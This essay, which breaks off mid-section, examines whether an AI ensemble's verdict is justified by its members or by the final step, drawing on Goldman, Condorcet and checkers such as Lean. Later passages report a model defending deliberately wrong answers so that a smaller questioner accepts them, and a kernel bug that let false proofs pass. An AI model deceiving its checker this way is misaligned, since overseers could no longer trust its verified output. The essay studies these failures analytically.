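# Whether the verdict of an AI ensemble is justified by the reliability of its members or by the way their answers are combined

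## What it means for an AI ensemble's verdict to be justified

An AI ensemble is a set of AI models, or of separate runs of one model, that answer the same question. Each model or run is a member, and a procedure called the final step merges the members' answers into a single answer, the verdict. Developers build ensembles because every model makes mistakes that the others may avoid. Whether this gives anyone good reason to accept the verdict, and where that reason comes from, are questions for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that deals with knowledge and justified belief.

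Suppose three models judge whether X-rays show a fracture, and each is right 70% of the time. On today's X-ray two of them answer yes and one answers no, so the majority verdict is yes. Someone could justify that verdict by pointing to the models, which are right more often than wrong, or to the vote, which seems a sensible way to settle a disagreement. They could also point to the past record of the ensemble as a whole, or to the dark line on the X-ray. These answers can disagree about whether the verdict is justified when one of the things they point to is bad and the others are good.

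### How ensembles combine answers

The simplest final step is a majority vote. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as graders, uses a typical version in which three models each label a solution correct or incorrect and the label with at least two votes wins. If neither label gets two votes, the outcome is "undefined". A voting rule can also require more than a bare majority. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a protocol for AI-run computing infrastructure, each validating model signs its vote, and a quorum rule that adapts to the risk determines whether the votes suffice.

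An ensemble's members can all be the same model. In a common technique called self-consistency, a developer samples one model many times on the same question and takes the most frequent answer.

A weighted vote gives more weight to members with better records. Suppose a member answers yes-or-no questions correctly with probability π, and members err independently. The best weight for that member is the logarithm of its odds of being right, log(π/(1−π)). A member that is right 70% of the time gets a weight of 0.85 and one that is right 90% of the time gets 2.20, so one 90% member outvotes two 70% members. A member that is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one that is right less often gets a negative weight, so its yes counts as a vote for no. In the three-model case all the weights are equal, so the weighted vote is the same as a majority vote.

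A developer can measure the reliabilities behind these weights on questions with known answers, but Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, infer them from the pattern of agreement alone. Their procedure starts with a guess at each member's reliability and uses it to calculate how probable each candidate answer is on every question. It then re-estimates each member's reliability from the probability its own answers received, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Nine small models, each supplying a spread of answers and weighted in this way, reached 76.9% on 1,560 benchmark questions, 2 points above the best of the nine. Weights fitted on known answers did not do significantly better. Rozza and colleagues also note that if each member gives only one answer, no choice of weights can produce an answer that none of them gave.

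When the answers are numbers, ensembles average them instead of taking a vote. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) treats three models as one panel for marking student work. It combines their marks using several rules, including the mean, the median (which with three members discards the highest and lowest marks) and a mean weighted towards models with smaller past errors.

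In a debate, the members see one another's answers before any vote. In *SLMJury*, each of three models gives a reasoned judgement, then reads and criticises all three judgements and revises its own. The debate stops when all three agree. If they still differ after five rounds, the majority label becomes the verdict. Researchers dispute whether such exchanges improve the members' judgements or only combine the ones they already had.

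A judge is a model or a person that reads the members' answers and picks one or writes its own. In Model Council, a product of the AI search company Perplexity, three models answer a query at once, and another model reviews their outputs and writes a combined answer that shows where they agree and differ (Castellano, *What is Model Council?*). Judges make errors of their own, and the answers they read can make them more or less accurate. Kim (2026), in *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?*, gave one model 200 questions from FRAMES, a question-answering benchmark. It got 46.5% right alone, 41.5% when it saw three answers from a weaker panel, and 62.0% when it saw three from a stronger panel that also had more room to reason.

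The last method is the checker, a procedure that tests an answer against the question itself, regardless of how many members support it. For example, a test suite runs a candidate program and checks the results, and a proof checker goes through a proof line by line. An answer from only one member out of three can win if it passes. But the answer must contain something to test. A proof checker can test a "yes" only if it comes with a proof.

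### Reliable processes and justified beliefs

A justified belief is one that is reasonable to hold. It need not be certain or even true. If a railway cancels a train one morning, a traveller who trusts the printed timetable has a justified but false belief about when the train will leave.

In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), the philosopher Alvin Goldman approached justification by looking at bad ways of forming beliefs. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation tend to produce errors, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce truths. From this contrast Goldman drew the theory now called process reliabilism, which holds that how justified a belief is depends on the reliability of the process that caused it. Someone who believes she has just seen a mountain goat is better justified after a good look from thirty yards than after a glimpse from far off, because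 good looks lead to fewer mistakes.

Reliability in this sense belongs to types of process, since only a procedure with many uses can be right 70% of the time. The words "of a certain kind" therefore matter in the three-model case, because the 70% may change if the X-rays come only from children or only from one bad scanner. Goldman did not specify how high the share of truths must be, and thought that the ordinary notion of justification leaves it vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) places the threshold somewhere below 100% and presumably well above 50%, which leaves it unclear whether 70% is enough.

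The theory has two main principles. Under the first, a reliable process that takes no beliefs as input, such as seeing, produces justified beliefs. The same test would be unfair for reasoning, since a bookkeeper who adds a column correctly will still get a false total if the figures are wrong. For processes that work on beliefs, Goldman therefore asked only for conditional reliability, which means that a sufficient proportion of the outputs are true when the inputs are true. Under his second principle, a conditionally reliable process produces a justified belief only if the beliefs it started from were themselves justified.

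On this account, whether a belief is justified depends on its history, which must be sound from the beginning. Goldman saw some appeal in the opposite view, that a person who reasons impeccably from poor beliefs has done as well as anyone could expect. He called this view "Terminal-Phase Reliabilism" and set it aside because a sound last step is not enough for knowledge. He also admitted in a note that his own principles have a weakness, since a series of fairly reliable processes may be extremely unreliable as a whole. If seven steps each succeed 90% of the time and any failure spoils the result, the whole series succeeds only 48% of the time, yet the result would still count as justified under his two principles.

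A vote is much more like the bookkeeper's addition than like seeing. It combines three answers into one without using the X-ray, so if the answers are bad, the verdict will be bad too. (A checker is different because it takes the question as an input, and a judge may do so too.) If Goldman's second principle applies here, a justified verdict needs both a conditionally reliable final step and members whose answers are themselves justified. Goldman later built a theory of justified group belief on this analogy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* recounts.

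We don't have to accept the analogy, though. We can equally well treat the whole ensemble as a single process that takes in an X-ray and produces a verdict. The ensemble is then like an eye, and all that matters is how often it is right. The choice between these descriptions determines whether the members must pass a test of their own or whether it is enough that the combination works.

### The verdict's standing and the user's

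A verdict can be justified even when a person is not justified in relying on it. Goldman describes a man, Jones, who has accurate memories of being seven. His parents, whom he has excellent reason to trust, falsely tell him that he had amnesia at that age and later developed pseudo-memories. Jones keeps believing what he remembers. His memory is still reliable, but Goldman judged these beliefs unjustified because Jones ignores strong evidence against them. A radiologist is in the same position if she has read a convincing but mistaken report that the three models learned from mislabelled X-rays. The report does not change how often the ensemble is right, but it changes what she may reasonably do with the verdict.

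It can also be reasonable to rely on an ensemble that is no longer reliable. Suppose a hospital tests an ensemble carefully, but a software update then breaks it overnight. Staff who don't know about the fault are still reasonable to rely on it the next morning, even though its verdicts have lost any justification that reliability gave them.

So the verdict and the person who receives it raise separate questions, and different evidence is available for each. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) contrasts the system's view, in which the majority is scored against the truth, with the user's view, in which only the votes are visible. The radiologist sees two votes for yes and one for no, and she wants to find out whether yes is true.

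The two questions are still connected. According to *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), the reliability of a computational process gives its user defeasible reasons to act on its outputs, meaning reasons that further information can overturn. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) makes the stronger claim that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. To count as reliable, the algorithm needs support from expert competence and sound scientific practice as well as a good score. His cautionary example is a neural network from 2016 that sorted 1,850 photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals and scored 0.954 out of 1 on a standard measure of predictive accuracy. Durán argues that even if the network sorts the photographs correctly, nobody is justified in believing that a person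 is a criminal because of the shape of his face.

A person can have good reasons for a belief and still hold it for bad ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* gives the example of a woman who sees a blue jay in her back yard, and so has good grounds to believe that there is an animal there. If she believes it because a notorious liar told her so, her belief is still unjustified. Likewise, a patient who has the ensemble's test record but accepts the verdict only because he hoped for it is not justified in believing it.

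Goldman's theory is externalist, meaning that a belief can be justified by facts the believer cannot access. People often forget their original evidence, and he thought their beliefs could still be justified. Internalists require reasons that the believer can give. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) calls for both kinds of justification at the level of a society, with reliable channels for passing on truths and people who hold what comes through them to internal standards.

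None of this requires that models believe anything, and whether they do is an open question. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) treats it as an experimental question and interprets belief as a degree of confidence that ought to change with the evidence. Goldman's principles are about beliefs, so they do not apply word for word to a model's answer. But they depend on the share of a process's outputs that are true, and an answer is true or false whether or not anybody believes it. *Grounds for trust* (2019) applied the theory to computer simulations and left its formulation largely unchanged. Goldman himself allowed for a use of "justified" where there is no belief yet, as when one tells an undecided friend that she would be justified in believing something. A verdict can be justified in that sense if someone would be justified in believing it. Philosophers who write about committees and courts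 have similarly argued over whether a group really believes its conclusions or merely accepts them.

### Condorcet's theorem and the three-model case

The hope that a verdict can be better than the members behind it rests on a theorem that the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it for a choice between two alternatives, one of them correct, with two assumptions about the voters:

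1. Each voter is right with the same probability, and that probability is greater than one half.
2. The voters are right or wrong independently, so that one voter's error tells you nothing about whether another has erred.

If both conditions hold, the probability that the majority is right increases with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty as the group grows without limit. The votes are like repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the right answer. A few tosses may come out mostly wrong, but over many tosses the share of correct ones settles near the coin's probability of being correct, which is above one half.

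With three models at 70% there are four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Probability | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 0.7³ = 0.343 | True |
| Two right, one wrong | 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441 | True |
| One right, two wrong | 3 × 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.189 | False |
| All three wrong | 0.3³ = 0.027 | False |

The first two rows add up to 0.784. In general, if each member is right with probability p, the majority of three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1−p), which simplifies to 3p² − 2p³. Here that is 3(0.7)² − 2(0.7)³ = 1.47 − 0.686 = 0.784, so voting raises accuracy from 70% for each model to 78.4% for the ensemble. Five such models would reach 83.7%, and eleven would reach 92.2%.

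Both assumptions matter. If each member is right only 40% of the time, the same formula gives 35.2%, so the vote is less accurate than a single member. And if the three models miss exactly the same questions, the vote is right on 70%, no better than one model alone. Shared training could produce some of this overlap.

Even when the assumptions hold, the numbers are hard to reconcile with Goldman's second principle. Suppose that justification requires a reliability of 75%. None of the three members reaches that threshold, so their answers are unjustified, and under the principle a verdict based on them is unjustified too. Yet combining their answers gives the right verdict 78.4% of the time, which is above the threshold.

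A second difficulty is that the definition of conditional reliability does not specify how well a majority vote should do when an input is false. When all three inputs are true, the vote's output must be true, so the vote satisfies the definition perfectly. But all three are true on only 34.3% of questions. On 63% the members disagree, so at least one input is false. Goldman made the definition for reasoning from premises, which one hopes are all true, whereas people build ensembles largely for the questions on which the members differ.

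There are four main views on what justifies an ensemble's verdict. On the member view, the justification comes from members that are themselves justified or reliable. On the final-step view, it depends only on the quality of the final step, which combines the members' answers. On the whole-system view, it depends on the reliability of a single process made up of the members, the dependence between them and the final step. The evidence view holds that a verdict is justified by the evidence and reasons that support it, so even a very reliable ensemble may give an unjustified verdict.

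## The view that justification comes from the members

The main attraction of the view that justification comes from the members is that a group learns about the world only through them. Suppose three people each read a horoscope, conclude that it will rain tomorrow, and then vote. The count is correct and the vote is unanimous, but the group has no reason to expect rain because none of its members had one. If voting could justify the verdict here, any three people could justify their guesses by voting on them.

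Goldman developed this idea in a 2014 essay, "Social Process Reliabilism". He modelled justified belief in groups on his account of individuals, in which good reasoning needs good premises. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey rejects his account because it neglects the evidence behind members' beliefs, but she still regards it as the most detailed version of the member view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

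### Goldman's two principles

Goldman distinguishes two ways a group can form a belief. In "horizontal" belief formation, the group infers something new from beliefs it already holds. In "vertical" belief formation, the members' beliefs about a claim become the group's belief about that same claim, as when three models' answers about a fracture become a majority verdict. His two principles concern vertical belief formation.

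Under the first, which can be called the proportion principle, a group's belief is better justified, other things being equal, when a greater proportion of members justifiedly believe it and a smaller proportion justifiedly reject it. In the X-ray example, two models answer yes and one answers no. If all three answers are justified, two thirds of the members justifiedly support the verdict and one third justifiedly oppose it. If only the no answer is unjustified, no member justifiedly opposes the verdict, so it is better justified. If only one of the yes answers is unjustified, the verdict still wins the vote but has no more justified support than its opposite.

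Under the second, the process principle, a belief that a group forms by aggregation is justified only if the aggregation process has high conditional reliability, and only to the degree that it does. For example, three excellent models might all answer yes, while a faulty script ignores their answers and picks yes or no at random. The script gives a false verdict half the time even when every input is true, so its verdicts are unjustified however good the models are.

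Even the leading version of the member view gives a necessary role to the final step, in which the members' answers are combined. The view is distinctive because it also requires that enough of the members who brought about the verdict were themselves justified. Goldman does not say how many is enough, and the proportion principle only compares better and worse cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the requirement cautiously, as something that the analogy with individual reasoning "might mean".

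Goldman (2004), in *Group Knowledge Versus Group Rationality*, illustrates how much the process matters with a weather bureau whose five forecasters independently predict rain or no rain. Two of them are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. A majority vote is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than following one of the two best forecasters. The best weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. It follows the two best forecasters when they agree and the majority of the other three when they don't.

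Another reason to take one claim at a time is that majority votes on connected questions can be inconsistent even when each voter is consistent. Suppose three judges must decide whether a contract was valid, whether the defendant breached it, and whether he is liable, which he is if and only if the first two answers are yes. One judge thinks that the contract was valid but that he did not breach it. Another thinks that he did what the contract forbade but that it was invalid. The third answers yes to all three questions. By majority vote, the contract was valid and the defendant breached it, but he is not liable. An AI ensemble that votes separately on connected questions can produce the same kind of inconsistency, however well its members reason.

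Bernhard (2015), in *Can We Know?*, a thesis on justified group belief, points out two differences that weaken the analogy with individual reasoning. When a person infers a conclusion from several premises, one unjustified premise leaves the conclusion unjustified, whereas an unjustified member only lowers the group's degree of justification. A person's inference also usually leads to a new claim, whereas a vote repeats an answer that some members already gave, as when yes, yes and no yield yes. Goldman accepts both differences, but Bernhard finds his defence of such adjustments lax because it amounts to saying there is no good reason to forbid them.

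### Why Goldman counts beliefs and justifications separately

In Goldman's main example, the British Museum has 100 guards. Twenty of them justifiedly believe that a guard called Albert is planning to steal a painting, and they infer that some guard is planning a theft. Another twenty draw the same conclusion from a justified belief about Bernard, and another twenty from one about Cecil. Sixty of the 100 guards therefore justifiedly believe that some guard is planning a theft, so under majority rule the group believes it too.

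But only twenty guards suspect Albert, while another twenty suspect Bernard and another twenty suspect Cecil. Under majority rule, the group therefore doesn't believe that any one of these men is planning a theft. If the group's belief in a plot could be justified only by inference from its other beliefs, it would be unjustified. Goldman answers that the justification comes from the sixty guards, each of whom has good grounds for the conclusion. The same thing happens when three models report a fracture on an X-ray because of three different features of the image, since a vote passes on their answers but not their grounds.

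If a group's justification is derived from its members separately from its belief, the number of members who hold the belief can differ from the number who are justified in holding it. Bernhard shows this with a simpler case. Mary and Clair are evolutionary biologists who believe, with excellent grounds, that creationism is false. Rachel believes it too, but only because her religious cult teaches that humans arrived by spaceship three thousand years ago. The group is unanimous, but only two thirds of its members are justified. If Clair had also got her belief from the cult, the group would still be unanimous, but its belief would be unjustified.

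A tally of models' votes hides the same difference. Two models may both answer that an X-ray shows a fracture, one because of the break in the bone and the other because of a label that the emergency department prints on its films, which is a poor guide to fractures. The member view explains why the second answer should add nothing to the verdict's justification, even when it happens to be true. It also implies that we can't tell how justified a verdict is from the number of votes.

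### Whether a speaker's thinking counts for the hearer

Goldman's account requires that justification pass from one believer to another, because a group and its members are not the same believer. He drew on the philosopher Sanford Goldberg for this idea, whose book *Relying on Others* (2010) is about testimony, the philosophical term for learning something by being told it.

Goldberg starts with memory. Suppose a man remembers that the garden gate was open last night. If he only glimpsed the gate through fog, his belief today is no better than that glimpse, however good his memory is. Reliabilists therefore count the original seeing as part of the process that produced the remembered belief. In a passage that Bernhard quotes, Goldberg sees "no reason in principle" why a process that can extend back in time within one person cannot also extend to another person. On this view, if a neighbour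 tells the man about the gate, her look at it becomes part of the process that determines whether his belief is justified.

Goldberg's most distinctive argument is about a speaker who is almost reliable enough. She glances at a familiar-looking object that is partly hidden, some way off and badly lit, and says what it is. She happens to be right, and the hearer believes her. Goldberg thinks that the hearer does not know what the object is. He argues that the problem isn't the kind of luck that can keep a justified true belief from being knowledge. The hearer also does everything he does when he learns something from a good speaker. Goldberg concludes that the hearer's belief is not justified, and that the fault lies in the speaker's glance.

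The reply is that only the hearer's own processes affect whether his belief is justified. Anna-Sara Malmgren, in a review of *Relying on Others*, supports this with Goldman's 1979 remark that justification depends on how a believer "deals with his environmental input". A hearer who trusts sensible people and watches for signs of lying has dealt well with his input, even if the speaker looked carelessly. Her carelessness may prevent him from knowing, because knowledge depends on many things outside a person's head, but it doesn't follow that his belief is unjustified. Malmgren has no stable intuition about whether the hearer in the glance case knows, and thinks that Goldberg has at best shifted the burden of proof.

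She also asks how far back the process would extend. If I see someone running from the beach and conclude that a tsunami is coming, the reliability of my belief depends on what the runner saw, though the runner has told me nothing. Suppose a woman teaches her grandson how to choose trustworthy news sources, and sixty years later he forms a belief from a news report. Her thinking affected how reliable his belief is, but it seems odd to include it in the process that produced the belief. Ensembles raise the same difficulty, because a model's answer depends on the doctors who labelled its training X-rays. A defender of the member view has to explain why the process includes the model but not the doctors.

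In an ensemble, the models can be treated as the speakers and the final step as the hearer. On Goldberg's account, how each model handled the X-ray directly affects whether the verdict is justified, while on the reply only the final step's handling of the answers matters. A judge that compares each model's explanation with the image can do this well or badly, but a vote counter only adds up the answers, so there is almost nothing to assess. Anyone who accepts the reply has nearly accepted the final-step view.

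Goldman avoids this choice. As Bernhard explains, Goldman thinks testimony is the wrong model for groups, and compares members' beliefs to the thoughts from which a single person reasons. The members' processes then belong to the believer being assessed, so even someone who rejects Goldberg's account can include them in the assessment. This comparison is natural for self-consistency, where all the answers come from one model, but more strained for three models from three companies that share only the script that counts their votes.

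Goldberg's idea also supports the member view less than it seems to, because on his account justification depends on the reliability of the whole extended process. When a hearer simply believes one speaker, that process is exactly as reliable as she is. With several speakers, its reliability can differ considerably from theirs. For example, the majority verdict of the three independent 70% models is right 78.4% of the time. If the threshold for justification lies between 70% and 78.4%, the extended process is reliable enough but no individual member is.

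### The objection from many weak voters

In a large ensemble, the majority can be far more reliable than any of its members. Suppose 1,001 models answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 55% of the time, and they err independently. On average, about 551 of them answer a question correctly, with a standard deviation of about 16. The majority is wrong only when 500 or fewer are right, which is more than three standard deviations below the average, so the majority is right about 99.9% of the time.

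None of the 1,001 models is much more accurate than a coin toss, so none is justified in its answer. The proportion of members that support the verdict with justification is therefore zero, the same as if they had all tossed coins. Yet the verdict is wrong only about once in a thousand questions, and under Goldman's theory a single model with that record would be justified in its answers.

Such an ensemble need only be possible to test the member view, because the view is a claim about what justification consists in. There is reason to doubt that one exists. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in a handbook chapter called *Social Epistemology*, warn that theorems on which huge groups are infallible rest on inappropriate premises, and models that share errors would do much worse than 99.9%. The weather bureau illustrates the same point with five people. When its two strong forecasters disagree,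 the majority of the other three is right 65% of the time, which is better than tossing a coin to choose between the experts. If a 60% record is too poor for justification, that improvement adds no justification under the proportion principle.

One reply is that a voter who is right 55% of the time is slightly justified, and that many slight justifications add up to a strong one. People do call some beliefs better justified than others, and Goldman already accepts degrees of justification for groups. But he treats members' justification as all or nothing, so his account would need a rule for adding up small amounts. The proportion principle is the wrong rule, because under it a group of three that splits two to one (67%) is better justified than a group of 1,001 that splits 551 to 450 (55%).

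When voters are independent and equally reliable, the reliability of their verdict depends on the margin in votes. Suppose that yes and no were equally likely to begin with. In a split of two to one, one vote on each side cancels out, and the verdict is as good as the single vote left over, which is right 55% of the time. In a split of 551 to 450, the margin is 101 votes, each of which multiplies the odds in favour of the verdict by 55/45, giving odds of more than 600 million to one. (The ensemble's rare mistakes come from questions on which the vote is nearly tied.) Goldman could answer that his principle compares groups only when other things are equal, and these groups differ in size. But then the principle leaves out the size of the group, which is what makes the verdict so reliable. He would have to admit that most of the verdict's justification comes from the number of voters and their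 independence, neither of which is a property of any member.

Perhaps the threshold for justification is lower for an answer that goes into a vote than for one that somebody relies on directly. The threshold is vague, but vagueness does not explain why the same answer from the same model should be unjustified on its own and justified as one vote among 1,001.

The lower threshold has no obvious place either. The majority verdict of about 24,000 independent voters who are each right 51% of the time would also be right 99.9% of the time, so 55% is already too strict. Even voters who are usually wrong can be useful. If 1,001 independent models are each right only 45% of the time, a final step that reports the opposite of the majority is right 99.9% of the time. A rule that requires members to be right more often than wrong would exclude these models. That final step would also fail the process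 principle, because it gives a false verdict whenever all its inputs are true.

The most promising reply treats the members' votes as observations, as a scientist treats the readings of 1,001 cheap thermometers, instead of assuming that the final step takes over the members' beliefs. The input is then the fact that 551 models answered yes and 450 answered no. Someone who has counted carefully is justified in believing that, whether or not any model is justified in its answer. The step from the count to the verdict is also highly reliable, so the reply satisfies both parts of Goldman's 1979 rule for reasoning. Reliabilists can give evidence this role without giving up their view, and Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and Its Rivals*, is cautiously optimistic about theories that combine reliabilism with an evidence-based approach.

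This gives up the member view, because the members no longer have to be justified or believe anything. They matter as thermometers do, because their outputs vary with the facts. The step from votes to verdict also depends on the models being right more often than not and erring independently, and a script that counts votes contains no information about either. If the justification is supposed to come from an inference, somebody has to make that inference, and in an automatic ensemble perhaps nobody does.

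### A verdict that no member believes

All three replies assume that the members have an answer to the question. *Justified Group Belief, Group Knowledge and Being in a Position to Know* (Koscholke 2020) describes a group whose members don't. The founder of a lemonade company protects her secret recipe with a password that has as many characters as she has employees. She tells the first employee the first character. She tells the second what the second character must be if the first is such-and-such, and so on. No employee can work out the last character alone, so none believes anything definite about it, but their combined information determines it. Koscholke argues that the group knows the password, and so has a justified belief that no member shares.

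Lackey's work suggests the objection that the employees are only in a position to know the password. They have not yet put their pieces together, so they are like a person with an unopened letter on her desk, who does not yet know what it says. Koscholke answers that people know many things they have never thought about, such as trivial consequences of what they know, and that the founder could naturally describe her plan as making sure that the whole group knows the password. He does not regard his arguments as conclusive. The unopened letter seems the better comparison until the employees talk to each other.

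Once they do, the objection loses its force, and the kind of final step matters. A vote on the last character would fail, because nobody has an answer to contribute. A judge that reads all the employees' statements could work through the chain and write down the correct character, and it would be justified even though no member had believed the result. Goldman could call this horizontal belief formation, in which a group reasons from some claims to another, and could still require that each employee's information be justified. But the proportion of members who justifiedly believe the verdict is zero, so his proportion principle cannot explain why the verdict is good.

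## The view that justification comes from the final step

When a judge works out the lemonade company's password from the employees' statements, its verdict is justified even though no employee was justified in giving it. On the final-step view, which generalises from cases like this, only the quality of the final step matters, so poor members can produce a verdict as well justified as one from excellent members. Goldman rejected Terminal-Phase Reliabilism, which is the same idea applied to individuals. The horoscope example makes the view look hopeless as an account of voting, but it is much more plausible for checkers.

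### A proof checker as the final step

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write theorems and their proofs. A program called the kernel checks each proof and accepts it only if every step follows by Lean's rules, regardless of where the proof came from. Suppose it accepts two proofs of a theorem, one from an expert and one from a model that strings symbols together at random and succeeded after a billion failures. If the kernel is sound, meaning that it never accepts an invalid proof, the two proofs establish the theorem equally well. This is true even though the random model was not justified in believing anything, so its support is worthless on the member view.

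Mathematicians already rely on a final check. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, describes people all over the world filling the gaps in a large proof that someone else has planned, often without ever having met. The planner doesn't need to know whether the contributors are competent, because Lean's kernel will reject their mistakes.

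If a paper's Lean code has been checked and proves the theorem stated in the paper, readers can accept the theorem without considering how often the AI models that produced it are right. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers, and its models had worked for an average of three hours on each result, as the mathematician Benjamin Friedman reports in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to interpreting such code. OpenAI has since withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

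A member's reasoning can be wrong even when the final check succeeds. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, give a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x + 1)(x − 1)². When a user asked a chatbot to write this argument in Lean, the chatbot found the correct factors and returned a proof that Lean accepted. The same thing can happen unnoticed in research. A lemma in OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. Bastounis and colleagues claim that the Lean proof does not guarantee the written proof, but not that the written proof is wrong. A defender of the final-step view can agree, since on that view the checker justifies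 the theorem and not the reasoning that led to it.

The checker also doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the question. Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Xena gives a natural-looking Lean version that lets the numbers be zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, this version is false. That mistake is harmless, because no proof of a false statement will pass a sound kernel. A mistake that makes the statement too easy is worse. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately made such a mistake with Goldbach's conjecture, which implies that every even number from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes. His version replaces "equals" with a subtraction that stops at zero, so 3 + 3 minus 20 counts as 0, and the primes 3 and 3 pass as a solution for 20 and every larger even number. Of the 999,998 even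 numbers in his audit, the pair adds up only to 6, but all six kernels he tried accepted the proof.

A gap between a paper and its Lean code can appear without any intent to deceive. By Xena's count, 290 theorems in OpenAI's release have Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

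An expert can usually compare a formal statement with the original quickly. But the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof is among the longest in mathematics, depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in a library that an AI system wrote. The Xena post says that its author has met nobody who claims to have checked the most intricate of these definitions carefully, and that the best evidence for the statement is the existence of a proof. So in practice the final step includes a translation as well as a kernel, and the translation can be wrong. If one model writes both the statement and the proof, its reliability matters again, because it can succeed by choosing an easier statement.

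Even the kernel can have bugs. According to skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, which relays de Moura's account, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, in July 2026, and it passed only because of a bug. A malicious program could exploit the bug to get any theorem accepted (Lean release notes, 2026). The developers pushed a fix within an hour of receiving a small example. De Moura writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that users can now recheck a proof with four additional kernels, one of which has a formal proof of its own consistency. A false proof would then have to get past every kernel, though Kumar showed that one can get past two at once by exploiting a different bug in each.

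Friedman has a different complaint. He believes theorems that Lean has verified, but he calls this basically an appeal to authority and doesn't think he knows a theorem is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. Because his complaint is about the reader's knowledge, it gives no reason to think that a theorem with a lucky author is less secure than one with an expert author.

### When the members drop out

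Most checkers let some wrong answers through. A test suite, for example, will pass a program that fails only on inputs that nobody thought to try. Suppose that a share q of the candidate answers is correct, and that the checker accepts all the correct ones and a share f of the wrong ones. Of 1,000 candidates, 1,000q are correct and all of these pass. Another 1,000(1−q) are wrong, and 1,000(1−q)f of these pass too. The probability that an accepted answer is correct is therefore

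q / (q + (1−q)f).

| Share of candidates correct (q) | Share of wrong ones accepted (f) | Correct and wrong answers accepted, per 1,000 candidates | Probability that an accepted answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 and 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 10 and about 1 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 10 and about 50 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 500 and 25 | 0.95 |

*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) gives a more general version for checkers that also reject some correct answers. If v is the share of correct answers that pass, qv replaces q in both places where q stands alone.

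Suppose a fraction q of the members' answers are correct, and the checker accepts all of those and a fraction f of the wrong ones. The odds that an accepted answer is correct are then q/(1−q) multiplied by 1/f, where the first factor depends on the members and the second on the checker. The second factor grows without limit as f approaches zero. If f is zero, every accepted answer is correct however unreliable the members are, as long as they are sometimes right. For any larger f, their reliability still matters. If half the members' answers are correct, accepted answers are 95% reliable when the checker lets through one wrong answer in 19. If only 1% are correct, the checker can let through no more than about one wrong answer in 1,900 to reach the same reliability.

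The value of f in the formula depends partly on which wrong answers the members produce, so a defender of the final-step view can't treat it as a property of the checker alone. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found a strong correlation, on two programming benchmarks, between how often a model is right at the first attempt and how often its wrong programs pass the tests. Weaker models' wrong programs passed more often. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found the same correlation on three sets of programming problems. A developer who measures f with a strong model therefore can't assume that it will be the same for a weak one.

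Members might also try to get a wrong answer accepted. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), one model defended deliberately wrong answers to 198 difficult science questions while a smaller model questioned it for up to 12 rounds. The smaller model accepted 6.1% of the wrong answers. It accepted 9.1% when the researchers told the first model that its questioner was smaller and that it should keep up a convincing defence. The difference of six questions could be due to chance, but either rate would be far too high for an ensemble whose members are rarely right.

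The number of candidates also matters. If k wrong candidates each have an independent chance f of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − (1−f)ᵏ. This probability reaches 64% with twenty wrong candidates if f = 0.05, and with about a thousand if f = 0.001.

This is a practical problem because developers often sample answers until one passes. Suppose a model is right half the time on half of the questions and never right on the others, and that f = 0.05. If it gets one attempt at each question, 87% of the accepted answers are correct. If the same model keeps trying until the same checker accepts an answer, every question eventually gets an accepted answer, including the questions the model can't answer, and only 48% of the accepted answers are correct.

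Running the checker again on the same candidate helps with only some kinds of error, as *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) points out. If a checker errs at random from run to run, the majority of many runs will err less often than a single run. But a test suite that omits an important input omits it every time, and a model acting as judge may repeatedly accept the same bad argument.

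### What the final step can see

How good a final step can be depends largely on whether it uses only the members' answers, as a vote does, or also their reasoning or the question itself.

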